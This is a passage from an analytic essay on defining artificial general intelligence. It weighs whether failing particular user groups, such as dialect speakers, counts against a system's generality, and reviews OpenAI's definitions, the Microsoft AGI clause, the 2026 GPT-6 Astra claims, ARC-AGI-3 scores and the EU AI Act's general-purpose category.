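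| 5. Fully general | Every human mental task in every domain | None |

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that this scale fills a gap in the framework of Morris and colleagues, which classes breadth only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want more steps because forecasts of a system's effects and the choice of regulation both depend on how broad the system is. A specialized system may need rules only for its own industry, while a broad one can spread risks from one industry to another.

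Their case for degrees is convincing, but the levels are coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share Level 3, although Claude could also operate a computer and carry out longer sequences of work. Each level also has a cutoff, since someone has to decide what counts as mastering a domain. Hendrycks and colleagues use a finer scale and require a score of 100% for AGI. At that score, it doesn't matter how the results are combined, because an average can reach 100% only if every score does.

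A graded scale can still miss differences between user groups. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels depend on how many kinds of tasks a system can do, so the voice assistant could keep the same level whether it answered 40% or 98% of the dialect speakers' requests correctly. An evaluator could instead give a level for each group, such as Level 4 for standard speakers and Level 2 for a group whose requests the assistant handles reliably only when they concern timers and alarms. A law or contract that applies only to AGI would still need a single yes or no, so it would have to specify both the cutoff and the rule for combining the groups.

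## Must a general system work for everyone? The arguments

A rule for combining the scores of different user groups is useful only if those scores belong in a test of generality. Some would say that a system is less general if it fails the woman who asks about her deposit. Others consider the failure serious but unrelated to generality, and still others would stop using the word "general".

### Understanding people as a cognitive ability

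The most direct case for counting group failures is this:

1. A general system has to match humans in all the main cognitive abilities.
2. Understanding what people say and mean is one of those abilities.
3. A system that cannot understand the members of some user group lacks part of that ability.
4. Therefore, failing that group is a gap in the system's generality.

The framework of Burnell and colleagues supports much of this argument. Its ten faculties include perception, which covers speech comprehension, and social cognition, which includes theory of mind, reading someone's tone of voice, and cooperating toward a common goal. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. By that standard, skill in mathematics cannot make up for a weakness in dealing with people.

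Their faculties also include metacognition, a system's ability to monitor and control its own thinking. Lassiter and Bent report that Morris and colleagues treat metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a human for clarification, as a prerequisite for generality. For example, one voice assistant might mishear the woman and confidently explain the parking rules, while another also fails to understand her but notices and asks her to repeat the question.

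Some response failures fit the argument too. Burnell and colleagues treat the ability to ignore irrelevant information as part of attention. A model that gets a science question wrong because the user mentioned leaving school early has failed to ignore an irrelevant detail.

However, the same framework requires mastery of only one language. A critic can therefore argue that a system unfamiliar with a dialect merely lacks some facts, like a person who has never studied chemistry, and that nobody expects a general intelligence to know every fact.

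This objection is stronger for a foreign language than for a dialect. Speakers of two dialects of English can usually make themselves understood with some effort, so a system that handles only the standard variety has mastered English in a rather narrow sense. Nor does the objection excuse a system that fails to detect its mistake, since a listener can realize that a sentence made no sense without knowing the unfamiliar word. Undetected misunderstandings are therefore strong evidence of a gap in generality, but not knowing a language is weak evidence if the system indicates this.

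### Humans who cannot understand most other people

Nobody speaks most of the world's languages, yet people call one another generally intelligent. If the same standard applies to machines, a system can fail most user groups and still be general.

In a comment in the journal Nature in early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks defended this kind of even-handed comparison and argued that current language models already have general intelligence. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they start from the informal definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can ...". They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think people can recognize clear cases without one.

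Chen and colleagues weighed three levels of evidence for general intelligence, according to Erika Johnson's article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They held that leading models had reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third. They also rejected the idea that a general intelligence must know everything or solve every problem, because no individual human can.

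*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for the bias of judging nonhuman performance against an exaggerated view of human ability. The argument extends to user groups. An evaluator would show this bias by expecting a machine to follow every dialect effortlessly while forgetting that Philadelphia's certified court reporters got two in five sentences of African American English wrong.

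Several readers in the discussion at Daily Nous criticized the comment, and some of their points affect the argument about groups. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require a body. Their definition is also ambiguous, because "tasks that a human can do" could mean tasks that a typical human can do or that at least one human can do. If one human is enough, understanding the woman counts because her sister can do it, though the word "almost" would still allow a few exceptions.

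Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behavior alone. In principle, an enormous table with a stored reply to every possible message could give all the right answers without being intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know the answer came from a human brain, which lets us infer abilities we haven't seen. Someone who speaks one dialect of English could probably pick up another, because people generally can. Evaluators can't assume the same about a machine, so they have to test for it.

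Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require transferring knowledge between domains and adapting to new situations, and thought the comment dismissed such requirements too quickly. Kenny Easwaran focused on the assumption that humans have general intelligence at all. Chen and colleagues call the view that humans lack it coherent but set it aside. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that view, and anyone who does can agree that machines and humans are comparable and conclude that neither is general.

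Chen and colleagues reasonably answer Maudlin that we judge other people by their conversation and problem-solving without looking inside their heads. An evaluator could also test Conner's requirements through behavior, by checking whether a system detects when it has misunderstood someone, tries another approach and improves over the conversation, as people usually do.

The comparison with humans therefore shows that a general system doesn't have to understand everyone from the start, but it must still be able to recover from a misunderstanding as well as an ordinary person can. The comparison is also limited because it sets the system against one individual. If a neighbor can't follow the woman, she can ask someone else, but if every office she contacts uses the same system, she meets the same failure each time. If a company offers a system as a substitute for a whole workforce, it is fair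 to compare the system with that workforce, including the employees who speak her dialect.

### Ability and fairness

Someone could accept that the woman deserves better service and still deny that her experience says anything about generality:

1. Generality concerns what a system can do.
2. A system can have an ability and use it badly, or not at all, for some people.
3. Therefore, unequal results are a matter of fairness, and do not by themselves make a system less general.

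This argument depends on separating a system's cognitive abilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, and from its performance in a particular workplace or product. Burnell and colleagues make this distinction. They want developers to test all three, but their measure of progress toward AGI includes only the abilities.

Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A well-prepared student who panics in an exam has the competence but performs badly. They argue that researchers often treat a language model's failure as proof that it lacks an ability, when something else may have got in the way. They describe three such obstacles:

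- The test demands an extra skill. Researchers wanted to know whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers checked which one the model considered more probable.
- The system has too little computation. One experimental model filled a gap in a sentence with the wrong word, but chose the right one after the researchers let it run more internal steps.
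- Another process interferes. A neural network can learn a general method for a kind of addition while answers it memorized earlier still disrupt its results.

Comparisons with humans can mislead for the same reasons. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs in complicated sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they matched or beat the people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a single success or failure doesn't establish whether a system has a capacity.

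Intake failures are the hardest to dismiss as unfairness. If evaluators want to measure legal reasoning, the woman's dialect is an extra obstacle, which they can remove by giving the system her question in standard English. But if they want to measure how well the system understands speech, understanding her dialect is part of what they are measuring. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, since outsiders often can't separate the parts. By that standard, a company can't discount the speech recognizer's errors and report only how well the model behind it performs.

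Many response failures fit the argument well, such as the newer models' refusals that a short instruction can prevent. The dialect gap in mathematics and logic is harder to explain with this argument. Most of the gap remained when GPT-5.5 had more computation for reasoning, so a shortage of computation can't be the whole cause.

For use failures, the answer depends on what went wrong. If a user gets correct answers in an irritating style, the problem is with the system's propensities. But the models in the Oxford-led medical study may have lacked the ability to interview a patient, even though they did well when given the full case.

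The main danger in this position is that if a developer may blame every failure on conditions that were not ideal, no test can show that a system lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf respond by treating the question as an experimental one. A developer who thinks an obstacle is hiding an ability should identify the obstacle, remove it and see whether the results improve.

The distinction also limits what a developer can infer from a system's success. A system can do well because the test suits it, much as a student can pass an exam by cheating.

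A failure can be serious even if it shows unfairness rather than a lack of generality. For example, a librarian who can find any book but refuses to help immigrants has broad skills but should still lose the job.

### Learning to serve a new group

No developer can prepare a system for every way of speaking, because people keep inventing new ones. An alternative is to judge a system by how quickly it can learn to serve a group it doesn't yet serve. On this view, an initial failure is excusable, but a failure that continues after reasonable exposure to the group counts against generality. Researchers who define intelligence in terms of learning, such as Chollet, have the most reason to accept this view.

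An essay in The Hinternet (2025) argues against the idea with the example of Karakalpak, a Turkic language that about 870,000 people speak, mostly in Uzbekistan. It reports that in March 2025 ChatGPT was very good at analyzing Russian and Latin but poor at Karakalpak, and sometimes presented Turkish examples as a different language. The essay takes AGI to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. ChatGPT did not qualify, because people can speak Karakalpak and it could not do so reliably. The essay fully expected AI to handle the language by 2027, so its argument does not depend on the weaknesses of those older models.

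The next example is a village whose speech may or may not count as Karakalpak. The villagers have no name for it and don't need one. Humans can speak this way too, so on this argument a system that knows standard Karakalpak but not the village's speech is still not general. A defender might reply that engineers could quickly reconfigure the system for the village. But there are endless villages, and the same excuse would make a system that knows only English an AGI, since engineers could reconfigure it for Russian too.

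According to the essay, the only difference between Russian and the village's speech is political, because Russian has had centuries of standardization and imperial power behind it. It argues that tasks do not become "more real" because more people perform them. The essay then extends the argument to groups smaller than the village, such as five-year-old twins who start calling cows "bows" to get a reaction from their mother, and two lovers who say "cleepy" for "sleepy". The essay concludes that AGI is either impossible or defined by an arbitrary decision about which human activities count.

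The regress is a serious problem if "reconfigure" means that engineers have to collect data and retrain the system for each new community. They would never finish, and they would deserve much of the credit for each success. Even the eight hours of recordings that helped a system recognize Dutch children's speech would be hard to obtain in a village where nobody has recorded or transcribed anything.

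The problem is much less serious if the system does the learning itself. Someone who understands addition can add pairs of numbers they have never practiced. Millière and Rathkopf use addition to make a similar distinction. A system that has learned a general method is competent, but one that relies on a huge table of memorized sums isn't, because it can't handle a new sum. Likewise, a system with a good general method for picking up speech from conversation would not need to be reconfigured for each village.

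This also answers the comparison with a system that knows only English. It would be hard to call that system general if it needed a new round of training to learn Russian. But if it could learn Russian from a textbook and a few months of conversation, it would resemble a person who speaks only English, and nobody doubts that such a person has general intelligence.

Majumdar objects that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out learning every possible task, but a system doesn't have to do that to learn human dialects.

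Chen and colleagues reject the emphasis on learning speed, arguing in a passage quoted at Daily Nous that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true of the chess both can already play. But learning speed matters to people whose dialect a system hasn't learned, because they can get help from a system that learns it in one conversation and not from one that needs ten years.

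Evaluators could measure this ability directly by inventing a dialect that no system could have seen in training, with regular changes to English sounds, grammar and vocabulary. They could count how many exchanges a system needs before it answers questions in the dialect as accurately as in standard English, and set a limit based on how long people take to learn the dialect. They would still have to choose the limit, but they would not have to decide in advance which villages matter.

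They would also have to test whether the system retains what it learns. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a conversation, and that robust behavior requires keeping new knowledge over time. If the system didn't retain the woman's dialect, she might have to teach it again every day.

Learning helps less with the other kinds of failure. A system can't easily learn from users who see no reason to complain, and users often can't tell that it would have given someone else a better answer or that they themselves left out an important fact.

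The essay also claims that people use language mainly to share feelings, and that passing on information is a specialized use. No learning test would settle this. A system might learn from one sentence that "bow" means cow and still have no part in the twins' enjoyment of saying it to their mother. That is a good reason to doubt that everything humans do is a task, but it has little bearing on whether a system can explain the rules on deposits.

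### Who should decide what "general" means

The arguments so far treat generality as something researchers could define correctly if they thought hard enough. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues dispute this in *Unsocial Intelligence*. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Deciding which abilities and people count as part of general intelligence requires judgments about what is valuable.
2. The people who now make those judgments are mostly technical experts and companies, while the consequences affect nearly everyone.
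3. When experts' value judgments affect other people, those people should have a say in them.
4. Therefore, the people whom AI affects should help to define what it is for.

People aren't all good at everything, so critics ask why some writers assume that a general intelligence should be. They also object that researchers defend definitions as "useful" without saying for whom. A definition that helps a laboratory compare two models may not help a deaf person who wants to know whether either one understands sign language.

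They also use the idea of inductive risk to argue that social values should influence how people define AGI. The idea is that the evidence required for a claim should depend partly on the consequences of being wrong. The Ohio emergency service shows how this might work. Court and colleagues suggest that buyers who hear about superhuman AI may trust it to translate for people who speak other languages, on the assumption that something is better than nothing. If such a claim is wrong, the person texting for an ambulance may be harmed, whereas a seller who wrongly withholds the claim mostly just loses some business. That difference is a reason to demand evidence from each language community before calling a system general.

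Publishing the reasons behind a definition may not be enough. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Developed countries supplied 89% of the government reviews of its summaries for policymakers. Even when the panel explains its choices, people without specialist training may not be able to work out how a different choice would have affected them.

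They also give an example of the harm exclusion can do. In India and Nepal, women were the main users of many local forests, but some community forestry groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had housework to do. The groups were less fair and less effective as a result. Similarly, a panel of AI researchers might never think to test a dialect that its speakers would have mentioned right away.

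Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that specialist knowledge is indispensable. They suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue, rather than a referendum on every question. The objection that the public can't vote on whether a system understands Nepali is correct, but it doesn't apply to their proposal. People who speak a dialect could help decide whether it belongs in the test and how much error is tolerable, and evaluators would then measure the result.

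A harder problem is that participation doesn't guarantee any particular answer. An assembly drawn from the whole population might include no speakers of the woman's dialect, or the other members might outvote them. The speakers could also disagree, since some may want the system to understand them and others may worry about surveillance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that participatory methods have limits. Their argument gives good reasons to consult the people whom a system might fail, but an evaluator can't use it to decide in advance whether those failures should count against generality.

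### Dropping or demoting the term

Researchers could avoid the trouble with the word "general" by no longer using it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, propose abandoning the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. They think any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary, because there are a vast number of possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weigh them against one another.

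They describe typical human intelligence as "familiar" and AI as "strange". A strange intelligence may excel at something people find hard yet make a mistake that hardly any person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that bizarre failures on a few tasks don't disprove general intelligence, just as people's susceptibility to optical illusions doesn't disprove theirs. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't prove that a system has broad abilities.

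But a group failure, unlike an isolated blind spot, can affect many of a person's goals at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view leaves room for this, because they hold that generality is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. They also ask who the "us" is when people call an intelligence familiar to us. A student from a rich Western country may find a hunter-gatherer's intelligence less familiar than a neighbor's. Similarly, testers who all speak the standard variety of a language could misjudge a system's failure on a dialect.

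*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects mainly to AGI as a goal for the field. Two of the six "traps" it describes concern users directly. One is generality debt, which means relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone important decisions. For example, a company might describe its assistant as able to help anyone with anything, and so never decide which languages it must handle well or how to test them. The other is normalized exclusion, in which researchers plan technology for everyone without involving many of the communities it is supposed to serve.

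They recommend replacing the single goal with many specific ones and including more communities and disciplines in choosing them. They admit that they can't rule out that a better definition would solve these problems. But they think people want AGI as a goal largely because it would give the whole field one vision, which conflicts with having many specific aims. They also expect the word's associations to encourage hype however carefully researchers define it.

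Their argument is more convincing against general intelligence as a goal than against "general" as a description. "Healthy" is too vague to be a hospital's only target, but doctors can still describe a patient that way. Likewise, a researcher could stop aiming at AGI and still want a way to say that a chatbot is broader than a chess program.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, goes further and rejects the concept itself. In a post from October 2025 that appears in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, Vallor compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning materials released, and the aether, an invisible medium physicists once thought light traveled through. Scientists gave up both ideas when they found better explanations. Vallor argues that "general intelligence" refers to nothing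 real, and that a richer account of separate capabilities can explain whatever it seemed to explain. According to an abstract of one of Vallor's talks at the Santa Fe Institute, scientists should ask which capabilities people and the planet need and don't yet have, instead of when AGI will arrive.

The best reply, from a post at 4gravitons, is that AGI can be a sensible name for a product even if it is a poor scientific concept. "Word processor" doesn't name a single natural ability, and word processors don't do everything that typists and secretaries did, but people know what the term means and the product transformed office work. AGI could similarly mean a machine that can do enough intellectual tasks for employers to use it in place of human workers.

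This reply defends the term but again raises the question of whom the system works for. A word processor that can't display Arabic script is still a word processor, but it's useless to someone who writes only in Arabic. Likewise, a machine might replace the staff of an advice center for most clients but fail those who speak a dialect. The center's manager would learn less from hearing it called an AGI than from a list of the clients it can serve.

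Other writers want to change the question without necessarily banning the word. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short response to the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the claim that AI has it can be true in one sense and false in another. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports on a *Science* article that proposes no longer judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

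Dropping the term would change which claim a group failure disproves, but the failure would remain. The woman's experience would be evidence against the claim that "this system gives reliable advice to tenants in this city", which both she and the company could check.

### Which failures count

The table shows whether a person who accepts each position should count a failure against a system's generality.

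| Position | Intake failure | Response failure | Use failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding people is a cognitive ability | Yes, especially if the system doesn't notice | Yes, if irrelevant details about the user distract it | Yes, if it fails to ask for or explain what the person needs |
| Humans also fail most groups | No, unless most people would have recovered from the misunderstanding | No, since people also treat one another unequally | No, unless most people would have done better |
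| Generality is ability, and unequal service is unfairness | Yes, if understanding speech or language is part of the claim | No, if removing an obstacle restores the answer | Only if the system lacks a skill such as interviewing |
| What counts is learning to serve a new group | Only if it continues after reasonable exposure | Only if it continues after correction | Only if it continues after feedback |
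| Those affected should help define "general" | They help decide | They help decide | They help decide |
| The term should go | It counts against a specific claim instead | It counts against a specific claim instead | It counts against a specific claim instead |

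## Who has declared AGI, and under which definition

OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI and reportedly agreed on a third with Microsoft. When its president suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he did not tie the claim to any of them. The model he was talking about qualifies as general under some definitions but not others.

### OpenAI's published definitions

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". The same sentence gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The definition doesn't require that benefit, so a system could meet it even if it understood only a tenth of the world's population.

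The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most" work. Suppose an economy has 40 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 60 care and manual workers who earn $30,000 each. A system that outperforms people only at the office work covers 40% of the jobs but 69% of the wages, so it counts as AGI if evaluators measure by wages but not if they measure by jobs. Measuring by wages also gives little weight to work for people who can't pay much. If a woman's sister explains her landlord's letters to her for free, that work may not count at all.

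In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objects that the charter's wording contains a value judgment, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She adds that the definition favors productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgment.

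OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This avoids the problem with using economic value as the measure but raises others. Johnson asks which humans the definition refers to and what the systems must be smarter at.

OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026) sets the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Generality comes first here, and wide access is a further aim. Access doesn't guarantee that the system works for everyone who has it, since a person could have the app on their phone and still be unable to make it understand them.

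### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreements

Under a clause in its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so for years a great deal of money depended on whether it had. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the relevant terms from 2019, when Microsoft first invested and OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

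The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for its contract with Microsoft. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a financial test the year before. Under this test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. That figure comes from documents OpenAI gave investors. The companies did not publish the agreement, and they did not confirm the number in their statements of October 2025 and April 2026.

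The test is a very odd measure of intelligence because profit depends on prices, costs and competitors. A rival that gave away an equally good model could stop OpenAI's system from counting as AGI without changing anything the system can do. The test makes more sense as a contract term, since accountants can check profits and the test would have protected investors against an early declaration.

That protection was important to Microsoft because OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature announcement. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Several terms depended on the panel:

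- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

The panel was an improvement because it gave the decision to someone other than the company making the claim. But the companies' announcement did not name the panel's members or its criteria. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how such a group would decide.

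In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. Two months later they replaced the terms. OpenAI (2026) says it will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive license through 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies, which is a strong inference because the payments and the license now end on fixed dates.

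### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Brockman was more cautious when asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to the technology site StudioMeyer, he answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become "a mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler also quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing".

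Brockman explained his view at more length in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognize a single moment as the arrival of AGI, but it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that most people's threshold for AGI would be crossed by either the previous model, Astra itself or the next one. For him, the important question is whether a system can learn from its user and "adapt to what your needs are", however engineers build its memory. This criterion comes closer than the charter to taking into account the people a system serves, because a system may adapt well to one person and badly to another. He didn't propose a test, but evaluators could measure how quickly Astra adapts to members of different user groups.

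On September 6, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X that "AGI has arrived", crediting Astra and the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train it. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations by Huang. In March he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that standard in September.

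Nvidia had a large financial stake in Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. It also notes that OpenAI's own launch posts listed benchmark results without using the word AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, but that doesn't make his claim false. The missing definition is a bigger problem because nobody can check the claim without one.

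By late November, after AI systems had helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, some of the discussion had moved on to the Singularity, an even vaguer threshold at which AI progress leaves human understanding behind. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that the world is not yet in "a post-human Singularity" because people still set the research agenda, but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Whether people direct research is a sensible thing to consider, but neither that nor a proof tests whom a system can serve.

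### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus offered a test in place of Huang's claim. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, describe their bet on whether AI systems will be able to perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If they can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of success to break even. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

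Roytburg gives three of the tasks: writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a movie, and mastering a new video game within hours. She uses the list to make the idea of a well-educated adult concrete, but hardly any well-educated adult could write that screenplay. The list mixes levels of ability because Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two essays that proposed criteria for AGI and for matching "leading humans".

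Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence. Some of the tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list are far beyond an ordinary person. But well before Astra appeared, Marcus and Brundage had fixed that list and Forrester had published its own, different definition, in August 2025. Moving goalposts therefore can't be the whole reason they disagree about Astra.

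### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Supporters of the AGI claim often cited Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

Playing a game takes many separate requests to the model, so information has to carry over from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model writes notes and decides which to keep. In the other set-up, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

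The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. The table compares the set-ups at the same setting.

| Effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra did almost as well at low effort as at high effort when its reasoning was preserved, but very badly at low effort when it wasn't. So the gap mostly reflects how well the system keeps track of what it has learned, not whether it can work out the rules.

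ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which tests every company's model under the same conditions. The other set-up measures how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. Customers often get those tools along with the model, so the higher score may be a better guide to what Astra can do in a product.

In the set-up that preserved its reasoning, Astra was also more efficient than people, needing fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who finished. This makes the comparison fairly demanding, because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

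ARC Prize still wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Earlier in 2026, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argued more broadly that people confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. ARC-AGI-3 is less open to this criticism than most benchmarks because a system can't pass it by remembering facts, but its games don't involve talking to anyone.

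### Which proposed tests vary the people

The AGI Society reviewed the claims about Astra by comparing the model with a long list of tests and frameworks. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. On the imitation game, for example, the review relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution remained open to independent scrutiny. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. Astra therefore can't be credited with coming up with the proof. For the same reason, a company with one model that solves mathematics and another that understands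 a dialect hasn't shown that either model is general.

The table goes through the main tests in the review and asks whether each one varies the people the system deals with.

| Test | What the system has to do | Are the people varied? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing test) | Pass for a human in a typed conversation | Partly, since judges differ |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | No |
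| Piaget-MacGyver Room | Solve problems with the objects in a room | No |
| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar home | No, only the kitchen |
| Robot student test | Earn a university degree | Only if teachers and classmates differ |
| Employment test | Do jobs that people do for pay | Only if the jobs involve different people |
| Psychometric tests | Answer questions from human mental tests | No |
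| Anytime Universal Intelligence Test | Adapt to computer-generated environments | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 and Atari games | Learn to play games | No |
| GAIA | Answer practical questions using tools | No |
| Task-duration tests | Complete longer and longer tasks | No |
| Robot control (Open X-Embodiment) | Operate different robots | No, only the robots and tasks |
| Robot Scientist | Plan and carry out experiments | No |
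| Driving safety (Waymo) | Drive safely in traffic | By chance, since the car meets whoever is there |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Perform eight of ten tasks | Not in the three above |

The *Levels of AGI* framework, also included in the review, varies tasks and skill levels but not users. None of these tests both requires a system to do the same task for several user groups and reports the results for each group. Some could reveal by accident that a system fails a particular group. A system doing the employment test as a receptionist would take calls from people with many accents, but one doing it as a bookkeeper might deal with hardly anyone.

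The imitation game seems the most promising, because a person is already part of it. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a hidden human, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. If the woman were the judge and wrote in her dialect, a machine that didn't understand her might give itself away. But a hidden human from another region might be just as confused, in which case the machine could pass by failing in the same way. The test would detect the failure reliably only if the hidden human were someone like her sister.

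GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, according to Scientific American. Repeating the test with judges and hidden humans from many user groups, and reporting the pass rate for each group, would give better evidence about generality. The test would still miss problems with accents and sign languages, because the conversations are typed.

### "Significant generality" in European law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and doesn't use the term AGI. A model counts as general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products.

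In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission used a two-part rule of thumb to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model presumably qualifies if its developer used more than 10²³ computing operations to train it and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission allowed for exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used ten times that much computing, because it performs a narrow set of tasks.

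The computing threshold is very low compared with AGI. Astra's 100,000 chips would pass it in about 17 minutes if each did a quadrillion useful operations a second. Brockman's and Huang's remarks did not change Astra's legal category. Putting a model on the market does matter, because the Commission's own evaluation powers begin only then, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out.

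The rule of thumb ignores user groups, which is a good thing here because developers of models in the category have duties, such as documenting how the model works. If failing speakers of a dialect made a model less general in law, a developer could escape those duties by serving people badly. A law that restricts broad systems therefore has reason to set a low standard for generality. The standard should be high when someone advertises a system as general.

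### One model, several verdicts

The next table applies five definitions to Astra. The last column shows what would happen in the hypothetical case that Astra understood almost nothing in the woman's dialect.

| Definition | Does Astra qualify? | If it failed speakers of the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: significant generality | Yes | No change |
| Forrester: learns skills, collaborates, and builds tools | Yes, at the lowest of four stages | Collaboration would be weaker |
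| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Unclear | Little change, unless much paid work required the dialect |
| Huang in March: can create a $1 billion company | Not shown | No change, unless it lost too many customers |
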